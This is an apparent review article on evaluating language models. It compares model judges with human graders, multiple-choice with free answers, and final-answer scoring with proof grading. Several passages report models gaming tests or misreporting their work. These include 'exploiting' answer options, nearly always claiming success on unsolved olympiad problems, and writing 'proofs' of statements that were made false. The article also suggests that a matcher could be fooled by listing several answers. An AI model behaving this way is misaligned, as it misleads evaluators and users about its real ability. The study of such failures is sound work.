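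The 2026 olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues is a more controlled test. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the grade by a known number of points. None of the models reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 with the experts, even with the marking scheme and reference solution. Without these, the highest kappa was 0.53. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Taking the most common of 16 grades improved on a single attempt by only about 5%.

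A more elaborate method helped more. The model first writes a defense of each grade from 0 to 7, then rates how fair the defended grades are, going back most often to those that look promising or that it has rarely checked. Compared with voting on ProofGrader's prompt, this raised the weighted kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for a mid-sized Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already at 0.66, gained nothing. These figures are rough because they come from only 48 solutions, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make themselves. Stronger judges released since Gemini 3 Pro may well do better.

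### When experts share no standard

Proofs are relatively easy to grade because experts know what a correct one looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied the grading of AI safety research proposals, where the standards are much less definite. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

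Before the discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues built the final test from those preferences, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Agreement on the resulting 92 pairs is about 77%, or 83% on the 50 pairs in which another researcher scored both proposals.

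The filtering makes the test usable, but it also means the 77% applies only to pairs in which at least one researcher saw a large difference and felt sure of it. On an ordinary pair of proposals, these researchers had hardly any shared judgment for a model to match.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* worked out that reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The objection seems fair, since some of the disagreements came from misreading, which more time might have prevented. Others were about how well a technique would work, and longer reading wouldn't necessarily settle those.

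The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the others scored within the margin of error of guessing. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the remaining gap. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, which is too large to rank the models with much confidence.

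### Biases and their corrections

Collecting more grades reduces random disagreement but not bias. The easiest bias to detect is sensitivity to the order of presentation. When Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals in a prompt, models changed the probability they gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points. Testers usually correct for this by asking in both orders and averaging the results. This removes the advantage of coming first, but models that were more sensitive to order still did worse after averaging, presumably because judgments that depend so much on order reflect little about the proposals themselves.

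Another bias in *TASTE* was that model judges focused on how well each proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the rubric told them not to. Deleting the question from the prompt raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

Length is harder to deal with. Voters and model judges may favor a longer reply because it looks thorough. A rating system can correct for that by adding the difference in length to the formula that predicts which reply wins, so that the ratings reflect only the wins that length doesn't explain. But some replies are longer because they contain more useful material, and the correction takes credit away from those too.

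The same problem arises with style. GPT-5's documents for GDPval had obvious layout faults, including stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its pages as images and let it choose the best of four attempts, among other changes, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points. That is a real improvement for a client who has to use the report, but much of it is probably noise to someone who wants to know whether GPT-5 understands accounting.

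A proof's appearance shouldn't affect its grade. Gonzalez and colleagues found that two of their judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, tended to favor proofs dense with LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas. The correlations were about 0.17 and 0.16, so formatting accounts for less than 3% of the variation. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency and still passed 38% of flawed proofs, so most of the leniency must have another cause.

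The evidence on whether judges favor their own output is mixed. GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, matched the experts less well on work by OpenAI's stronger models than on work by other companies' models. Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether judges favor proofs written by models from their own family. After adjusting for the experts' grades and each judge's general strictness, they found effects between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. These small effects are mildly reassuring about FrontierScience, where GPT-5 graded its own responses, though proofs may leave less room for favoritism than documents do.

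Stricter instructions apparently don't make a judge less lenient. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second, stricter rubric that penalized the use of advanced theorems without derivation, its correlation with the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Asking the judges for a plain pass or fail didn't reduce the leniency either. Ma and colleagues got large gains from marking schemes that tell a judge what a good proof of the particular theorem contains, but they compared a detailed scheme with none, while both of the rubrics in QEDBench were already written for the problem.

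### Fewer items and noisier grades

Grading a whole piece of work takes much longer than scoring an MMLU answer, which only requires comparing two letters. An expert's first GDPval comparison on a given task took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361, so grading costs about a quarter as much as the work itself. At that rate, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000, though experts were presumably faster on tasks they had already seen. The QEDBench experts spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,360 proofs, or at least 44 minutes per proof.

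GDPval's automated grader is faster and cheaper than the experts, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, 5 points less than they agreed with each other. After correcting for chance, agreement (pi) was at most about 0.31 between the grader and the experts, compared with 0.42 among the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it had no internet access, could run only Python and handled sounds other than speech poorly.

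A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more graders per task. With n tasks and m independent grades for each, the standard error of a model's score is

SE = √( task variance / n + grader variance / (n × m) )

If a model wins about half its comparisons, and tasks and graders each account for half of the variation (roughly what a pi of 0.42 implies), the standard error with 220 tasks and one grade each is 3.4 points, compared with about 0.25 for MMLU. Nine grades per task reduce it only to 2.5, because extra grades don't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. Using the same number of grades on 1,980 different tasks would reduce it to 1.1, but someone would have to write those tasks and do nearly seven hours of professional work for each.

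Grading whole pieces of work therefore measures the skill testers care about, but with fewer items and noisier grades. How worthwhile that trade-off is depends on how much the models differ. Among models as different as the 14 in IMO-Bench, an exam would need a correlation above 0.93 with the experts' proof grades to predict them better than the automatic grader does, and few exams are likely to reach that. The advantage disappears when models are closely matched. The experts gave o3 20.5% and GPT-5 20.0% on the 30 harder problems, and finding out which writes better proofs would take many more problems, however carefully the experts graded.

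## Does choosing the right option show that a model can produce the answer?

Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list of four cities. They may have guessed, ruled out Sydney and Melbourne, or recognized the name when they saw it. Defenders of exam scores think such cases add a little noise to a good measure, while critics think they make the exam a measure of something other than the ability to produce the answer. For questions with short answers, researchers can test how much the options help by asking the same questions with and without them.

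Blind guessing among four options lifts a model that knows 60% of the answers to 70%. A model that can rule out some distractors gains more. If k is the share of answers it knows and m is the number of options left on the other questions, it scores on average

score = k + (1 − k)/m

On a four-option test, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest will score 70% on average. If it can always rule out two distractors, it will average 80%. Testers can correct for blind guessing by reversing the calculation, which turns 70% back into 60%. But the same correction turns 80% into 73%, because it is based on blind guessing among all four options. Blind guessing also raises weak models' scores more, adding 20 points for a model that knows 20% of the answers and 2.5 points for one that knows 90%.

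### Separating and generating

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that guessing is only part of the problem with multiple-choice tests. They consider the set of all correct answers to a question, including every acceptable wording. A model that generates an answer has to produce one of these, while a model taking a multiple-choice test is given one and only has to distinguish it from several wrong answers.

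A model that could reliably check any single answer would also do well on multiple choice, because it could check the options one by one. But a model that does well on multiple choice may not be able to check a single answer, because one option is guaranteed to be right and the model can pick the least bad one without knowing whether it is correct. Generating an answer isn't always harder than checking one, though. It's easy to draw two networks that differ, for example by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be very hard to tell whether two given networks are the same. Chandak and colleagues conclude that the difficulty depends on the task, so the size of the gap between generating and checking has to be measured by experiment.

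In their best-known experiment, they tested how much the options give away by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right one without seeing the question. On items it hadn't trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. In one MMLU-Pro question about what bacterial cells lack, the right option lists six components and is much longer than the others. In another, nine options are in joules per kelvin and the right one is 0 with no unit.

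MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, partly because GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors to bring the number of options to ten. The added distractors made blind guessing less useful, but they also made the options easier to tell apart. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the common-sense test HellaSwag, also failed as a repair, because the classifier's score rose from 87% on HellaSwag to 93% on GoldenSwag.

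These results show that choices-only shortcuts exist, but they would raise MMLU scores only modestly. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and uses the classifier's shortcuts on the rest with the same 39% accuracy. It would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.39, or about 76%, compared with 70% if it guessed blindly on those questions. If it knew 90% of the answers, it would score 93.9% instead of 92.5%. The shortcuts matter more on MMLU-Pro, where the first model would score 76% instead of 64%.

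### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options and grading free answers by answer matching, in which a second model compares each response with the reference answer, as in FrontierScience's Olympiad part. They instruct the second model not to judge whether the response is correct, and to accept different wording and extra detail. For example, the response "Labrador" matches the reference answer "dog", but not the other way round. Numbers must agree within 1%.

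Matching is usually easier than judging an answer without a key, because the second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. The researchers tested this on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and the researchers measured how well several grading methods agreed with the program, using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, about 400 times as large, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it judged the answers without the key.

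Multiple choice reached a pi of 0.26, which is lower than guessing alone can explain. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 52% of the problems correctly without options. If it had known exactly those answers and guessed blindly at the rest, pi would have been about 0.75. If it could always rule out two distractors before guessing, pi would have been about 0.48. The reported figures imply that the model's result differed between the two formats on roughly a third of the problems, and in 85% of those cases it was right only with the options. Some results would also change if a model tried the same problem twice, but those changes wouldn't favor one format so heavily.

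This doesn't contradict Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' earlier finding that models' scores on GSM8K and on a multiple-choice version of it correlate at 0.86. That correlation concerns how ten or more models rank by average score, while a pi of 0.26 concerns individual answers from one model. An average can be accurate even when the individual verdicts are poor. When Chandak and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B each option separately and asked whether it was correct, its score was about 50%, close to the true 52%, but pi was only 0.43.

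No program can check free answers to most questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA Diamond questions by hand, all from four leading models of the time. On the questions that both graders considered suitable, the better matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other. Model judges without an answer key did worse, mostly because they marked wrong answers as correct.

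Without options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested scored 60%. So models of mid-2025, at least, still had room to improve on a test that had looked nearly saturated. The rankings of the 17 models also changed, with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moving up and some open models, such as WizardLM 2, moving down. Grading by answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they could see the options. They often solved the problem, found that their answer wasn't listed, and then started again or examined each option.

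Answer matching is seriously limited because many exam questions don't make sense without their options or have several right answers. Researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to reduce MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500 that seemed answerable without options. They then sampled 800 of these, and both graders accepted 493 as specific enough and having a single right answer. At that rate, only about 3,400 of the original questions would remain. In GPQA Diamond, 126 of 198 questions remained. Law, history and psychology lost a large share of their questions, while subjects with numerical answers lost fewer. The method works best where answers are already easy to check and covers the least in subjects where people write arguments.

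Chandak and colleagues also didn't test answers designed to fool the matcher. Because the instructions allow extra information, a model might list several possible answers, one of which matches. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only under answer matching would look suspicious. That is a sensible precaution, particularly if developers start to train against the matcher.

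### Newer models with and without options

The gap persisted in the next generation of models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 atmospheric science problems in two forms. In one, the model picked from four options. In the other, it wrote a program to calculate the answer, which had to be within 5% of the reference. The table compares three models' scores with those the guessing formula predicts from their calculated answers.

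| Model | Calculated answers | Predicted with blind guessing | Predicted with two distractors ruled out | Actual score with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 70% | 80% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6% | 62% | 75% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43.3% | 57% | 72% | 88.1% |

With options, all three models did better than they would have by guessing between two options. The options also changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4-flash beat GPT-5.5 by 8 points with options and trailed it by 6 without them. But the 670 problems are variations on only 67 templates, so chance could affect the ranking more than it would with 670 independent problems.

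Ran and colleagues checked several other explanations. Accepting calculated answers within 20% of the reference answer raised the scores by only 2 or 3 points. Faulty answer keys mattered more. The team found problems in 19 of the 67 templates, and removing those templates raised the scores for calculated answers by 6 to 18 points but multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. When the key is wrong, a correct calculation is marked wrong, but a model choosing among options may still pick the keyed answer. After the team removed those templates and corrected for guessing, a gap of 12 to 27 points remained.

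Having to write a program explains little of the gap for strong models. On the team's own set of 436 atmospheric problems, models that could code scored within about 3 points of their usual result when they answered in prose instead. GPT-5.5 with reasoning calculated 97.6% of the answers correctly, so seeing options could add at most 2.4 points. The gap must likewise shrink on any test that a model can nearly solve without options. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already have stronger successors, which probably need the options less on problems like these. The gap should last longest on questions that are still hard.

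News questions gave a smaller gap. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on one day's news stories, for 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots averaged 86.9% with five options and 70% to 71% without them. If they had guessed at random on the questions they missed without options, they would have scored about 77% with options. The gap was 22 points for GPT-4o mini, the weakest, and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. Three models graded the free answers against the key and agreed unanimously on 805 of the 850, which supports the claim that answer matching is reliable for short facts.

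All six chatbots kept their rank when the answer options were removed, unlike the models in Chandak and colleagues' study. The number of models and the spread of their scores probably explain much of the difference. The six chatbots scored between 69% and 96% in the main two-week test, while a group of 17 models includes more pairs with similar scores, whose order can change more easily.

The weakest agreement comes from questions about images. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, ranked seven models on three such tests, with and without options. Kendall's tau was 0.67 on one test, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on the third, which means the two formats ordered about 84% of model pairs the same way on the first test and 55% on the third. With only seven models, these figures are very uncertain. The multiple-choice rankings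 also changed with formatting. On the test with the lowest agreement, one model moved from second-last to first when the researchers changed the labels and punctuation of the options, such as using "A." instead of "(a)". Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how well a model handles labels, which has little to do with producing answers.

Answer options don't always help. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models recognize how urgently a patient needs care, and compares direct questions with conversations on 527 clear cases. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.3% on the direct questions and 72.7% in conversation, but GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% on both, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did 7 points better in conversation. Which of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 scored higher therefore depended on the format. This comparison is less controlled than the atmospheric science calculations, because a conversation differs from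 an exam question in more than its lack of options.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examines a case in which multiple choice lowered a model's score. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model got 71.7% of triage cases right in free text but 55.0% with options, because it kept choosing B where the answer was C. When the researchers shuffled which letter went with which level of urgency, its score with options rose to 69.8%. The model could evidently judge most of these cases but lost points because of how the options were laid out.

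*ClinEdge* (2026) compares free-text and multiple-choice answers from seven models on six unusual patient cases, each with an image. Of the 42 verdicts, 16 changed with the format. Ten were passes only in free text, and six were passes only with options. The 95% interval for the share of changed verdicts (25% to 53%) excludes zero, but this doesn't prove a real format effect, as the paper claims, because a share can't be negative and some verdicts would change even if the models answered twice in the same format. Six of the ten free-text gains came from a single spine case. The result is consistent with neither format always being easier, but it is weak evidence for how much the format matters.

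### How models use the options

A model that has calculated a wrong answer can use the options to correct it. If it gets 2.88 and the nearest option is 3.2, it can pick 3.2 and may well be right. Ran and colleagues found many such responses, including some in which the model wrote that its calculated value wasn't listed. An engineer who asks how thick a beam should be doesn't supply four thicknesses, so the same mistake would go uncorrected.

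Picking the nearest option is only part of the explanation. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. It found that when reasoning models were right with options but wrong without them, they had picked the nearest option in only about 23% of cases. In the other cases, the models must have used the options in another way, such as by working backwards from them or eliminating the wrong ones.

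To measure this, Raman and colleagues subtract what guessing would produce from the multiple-choice score:

exploitation = score with options − [k + (1 − k)/m]

Here k is the model's score without options and m is the number of options. A model that scores 60% without options and 90% with four options has an exploitation of 20 points, because guessing alone would raise its score only to 70%. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters gained 30 to 40 points from seeing the options before they reasoned, and the reasoning models generally had the highest exploitation.

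Those figures probably overstate the effect because a program graded the free answers. Raman and colleagues removed questions it couldn't handle, but it could still reject a correct answer in unexpected wording. A language model comparing each answer with the reference answer would accept more of those. The result is most convincing for mathematics, where different forms of an answer are easier to compare.

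The timing of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Raman and colleagues also had models reason about the question alone, then showed them the options and allowed only a single letter in reply. Multiple choice remained a good guide to free answers under this procedure, which helps defenders of exam scores because it keeps grading simple and removes much of the help the options give. But most reasoning models can't answer with a single letter. They start reasoning again once they see the options, which lets them use the information in them.

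Removing the right answer also reduces the help that the options give a model. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the right option in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. On those 68 questions, accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. A doctor who had worked out that a patient needed only reassurance would notice that this option was missing, but Llama 3.3 often chose one of the wrong treatments.

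Bedi and colleagues see this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Exam technique could also explain it. Medical questions often ask for the best of several imperfect options, and a model trained on them may pick a fairly good one over "none". Choosing "none" also requires the model to reject every other option, which is harder than finding the best one. Raman and colleagues found that one of their DeepSeek-R1 models also chose "none" too rarely. It did so in only 58% of the cases where "none" was right, though 85% of its "none" answers were correct.

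*Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models only on medical questions they had already answered correctly. When options were shuffled or added, most large models still gave the right answer, but small ones often didn't, which suggests that the small models had memorized answers. When shown one option at a time, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B, recognized right answers much less consistently. Of the other three large models, two became slightly less consistent and one improved. All models had trouble when no option was right. When only the instructions mentioned that possibility, most models recognized it less than 40% of the time. For a doctor using such a model, this fault is more worrying than a few points gained by guessing, because in a real case the right diagnosis may not be among the options considered.

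### Do models use the shortcuts?

A model doesn't necessarily use a shortcut just because the options contain one, as Chandak and colleagues accept. In one of their examples, the question whose right option was a bare 0 asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands reversibly. The total is zero because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone, about 2.9 joules per kelvin, both with and without options. When it saw the options, it picked 3.2 as the closest, although choosing the odd one out would have earned the point.

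*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) is the fullest reply to critics of multiple choice, although Balepur and Rudinger had helped write the critics' position paper earlier that year. The researchers gave 12 models items from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, both in full and with only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC items right from the options alone. The researchers then read the models' written reasoning to see how they had answered without the question.

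Some of the models' reasoning was shallow, as when one chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, rejected false statements or tried to infer the missing question. On ARC, the questions they inferred matched the original 83% of the time when they picked the right option and 9% of the time when they picked a wrong one. Inferring a question from its options takes some knowledge of science, so a high score without the question doesn't necessarily mean the test is worthless.

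This evidence has two weaknesses. First, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, although these passages passed three standard checks. Second, the ARC questions may have been in the models' training data. None of the inferred questions matched an original word for word, but a model could have memorized the gist of a question and still presented it as an inference.

The scores support the reply better. On ARC and MMLU, models did far better with the question than from the choices alone, so choices-only shortcuts can't account for most of their success. But on SuperGPQA, when GPT-5 mini and two other models didn't use reasoning, they scored almost as well from the choices alone as with the question, and shortcuts could explain nearly all of their results. With reasoning, the gap between the two scores widened again.

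A model given only the answer options has to rely on them, so removing the question can't show what it does when the question is there. To find out, a researcher has to change the suspected cue and keep everything else the same. Balepur and colleagues demonstrate this with an item about showing an exothermic reaction, where the right option was a car engine and the others were a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it picked the glass bottle. Making such edits to hundreds of items with their questions included would show how often models rely on these cues, and the shortcuts would be harmless if scores stayed the same.

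Some experiments already change one thing at a time while still showing the model the question. Shuffling the letters in the triage cases showed that the small Gemma model's answers depended on the layout. Raman and colleagues varied only the point at which models saw the options and found large effects. Together with the gaps in atmospheric science, these results are good evidence that models make heavy use of the options alongside the question. There is much less evidence that they rely on cues in the options that would work without the question. Rewriting distractors to remove odd lengths and missing units would therefore fix only the smaller problem.

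### Training on one format

Training experiments can show whether choosing and producing answers improve together. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 questions from MMLU, GPQA and four other tests in multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open formats. GLM4-9B, a small open model, initially scored 47.7% on multiple choice and 26.6% on open questions. The researchers then trained copies of it on different mixtures and tested them on held-out questions.

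More training on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score to 53.2% and left the open score at 26.6%. A mixture of the same size, with 30% of the questions in all four formats, raised the scores to about 51% and 31%, respectively. The full set of formats, which used about twice as much training data, raised them to 52.7% and 34.2%. Similarly, extra multiple-choice training barely changed the share of questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could answer in all four formats.

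This result bears on the dispute over why benchmark scores rise together. If one underlying ability produced both scores, training that raised one should have raised the other. Here a developer could add five points to a model's multiple-choice score without improving its answers to the same questions asked without options. However, the training was brief and the models were small. A 32-billion-parameter version of GLM4 was more consistent across formats before this training than the 9-billion-parameter version was after it, so the two skills may be harder to separate in the largest models.

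## Does a right final answer show that the argument is sound?

GSM8K offers no answer options, so a model has to produce the answer itself. It can still reach the right number by bad reasoning, and exact-match scoring gives it full credit. In an extended argument, readers mostly want the reasoning. Mathematics is a good place to test how much this matters, because graders can score the same response by its answer and by its proof.

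### How bad reasoning reaches the right number

A model can reach the right answer when two errors cancel. For example, a question might ask how many diagonals a pentagon has. Each of the five corners has diagonals to two others, and this counts every diagonal twice, so the answer is 5 × 2 / 2 = 5. A model that counts one diagonal too few at each corner and also forgets to halve the total gets 5 × 1 = 5. On a hexagon, the same two mistakes give 6 × 2 = 12, but the right answer is 9.

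A guessed pattern can also give the right answer by luck. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one, two, three and four points divide the inside into 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. A model that guesses that the number doubles with each added point will correctly answer 16 for five points. For six points it will answer 32, but there are at most 31.

A sound proof can't end in a wrong answer, so on any set of problems

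proof accuracy = answer accuracy × share of right answers that have a sound proof

A model that gets 90% of the answers right and argues soundly for two-thirds of those has a proof accuracy of 60%. If that two-thirds share were the same for every model, answer scores would overstate how well models argue but still rank them correctly. If the share varies a lot between models, answer scores can rank them wrongly.

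### The 2025 USA olympiad

In early 2025 the best models matched top human contestants on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number. High scorers on the AIME can qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues began testing models on that year's six olympiad problems within hours of the problems' release. Eleven models eventually made four attempts each at every problem. Two judges used a marking scheme to grade each attempt out of seven points.

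A version of DeepSeek-R1 released that May scored highest, with 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of requiring a proof, because the olympiad's problems are also harder than the AIME's. Problem 5 gives a better idea of it, since it has a short answer as well as a proof. It asks for all positive whole numbers k such that

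(1/(n + 1)) × [ C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ ]

is a whole number for every positive n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which is a whole number exactly when k is even. One small case therefore rules out every odd k and suggests the right answer, "all even k". The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven on this problem, though the answer takes only a minute to guess.

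Grading only the final answer can also underrate a model's reasoning. On Problem 5, the model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers work, then gave its final answer as just 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute the mistake to its training. Developers often reward models for putting a single checkable answer in a box, and QwQ apparently concluded that the box needed one whole number.

The judges recorded the first serious error in each solution. Flawed logic was the most common, and some models, especially o3-mini, called crucial steps "trivial" and skipped them. Models also often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general, which loses no marks when only the final number is graded. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success.

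### The same responses graded both ways

A direct comparison has to use the same problems. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with olympiad experience marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. Part of the collection covers 112 problems from contests that normally grade only the final answer. For these problems, the judges checked only proofs that reached the right answer.

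Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 got similar shares of the final answers right. When the researchers also required a correct proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. Models with similar final-answer scores therefore differed widely in how often their right answers came with a sound proof.

The judges' own mistakes could explain much of Gemini's loss but not o3's. Two judges graded about a tenth of the collection and agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

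0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives a p of about 5%. A model with a perfect proof behind every right answer would still seem to lose about 5%. The selection of responses is another possible distortion. If a model got the answer wrong, the researchers had it try again, and an answer that is right on a later attempt is more likely to be lucky. But that should have affected the three models about equally.

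Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3, which also had the largest gap between final-answer accuracy and proof accuracy.

### Research-level problems

Contest problems are short, and the methods for solving them are mostly well known. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collects harder problems from working mathematicians. The 2026 version has 77 problems, 23 of which the contributors describe as open research questions. Models can search the web and run mathematical software. Each problem's author grades the main solution from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote it, and a program checks the answers to follow-up questions.

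One problem is to find a formula for the number of graphs of a certain type at every size g. The follow-ups are to give the number at g = 3, 8 and 10,000. Grok 4 found a closed formula, which takes a fixed amount of calculation however large g is, and earned 3 out of 3. GPT-5 earned 2 with a formula that requires adding up g terms, although a computer could use that formula to calculate all three numbers.

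GPT-5.4 had the highest scores on both measures, with complete solutions to 49% of the proof tasks and 75% on final answers. The 49% covers all 77 problems, while the 75% covers only the 45 that have both follow-up questions and human grades, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of right answers with faulty arguments. The 49% also excludes incomplete solutions that made major progress. GPT-5.4 made no progress on only 9% of problems.

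Over the 45 problems, the correlation between follow-up scores and the mathematicians' grades was 0.51, so one measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Random error must lower this correlation somewhat, since each problem has few follow-ups. If the follow-up scores had a reliability of 0.6 and the grades 0.9, the true correlation would be 0.51 / √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.69. Final answers would then be a useful guide to proofs, as Schmitt and colleagues conclude, but a much weaker one than multiple choice is to written answers in school algebra.

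The errors in these proofs are hard to spot. A typical faulty solution contains just one bad step, such as an extra assumption or a "well-known result" that isn't true, and that step makes the problem much easier. Different models sometimes take the same false shortcut, so a user who checks one model against another could mistake a shared error for confirmation.

### One year later

Olympiad proof scores rose quickly. *MathArena* (2025), from a testing project run mainly from ETH Zurich, reports that no model reached 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The project's next report, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), gives scores of 95.2% for GPT-5.4 and 98.2% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 USA olympiad. A panel of three models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The problems differ from year to year, but easier problems could hardly explain a rise from below 40% to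 98%.

The table compares seven models on contests that score only final answers, on the 2026 USA olympiad, and on a test called BrokenArXiv.

| Model | Final answers | USA olympiad proofs | False statements not "proved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
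| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | 9.2% |

Across the seven models, final-answer and proof scores correlate at about 0.84, which supports using final answers as a rough proxy for proofs. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 4 points apart on final answers and 48 points apart on proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that contests this small can't reliably compare models. Even so, 48 points is about 20 of the 42 available marks, a large gap to attribute to an unlucky choice of problems.

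BrokenArXiv tests for unsound arguments without proof grading. The MathArena team altered 87 statements from the abstracts of recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. Any proof of a false statement must contain an error, so a judge only has to check whether the model presented a proof. GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on the olympiad but presented proofs for 62% of the false statements, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 95%.

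Contests don't reveal this fault because contestants who are asked to prove a statement know that a proof exists. Multiple-choice tests similarly guarantee that one option is right. A mathematician with a new conjecture has no such guarantee. GPT-5.5's much better score suggests that developers can reduce the problem, and newer models may have improved further.

These studies aren't fully independent, because Jasper Dekoninck of ETH Zurich worked on all of them, from the 2025 olympiad study to *Beyond Benchmarks*.

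### First Proof: ten unpublished problems

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research. According to Nature, its second batch, in June 2026, was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

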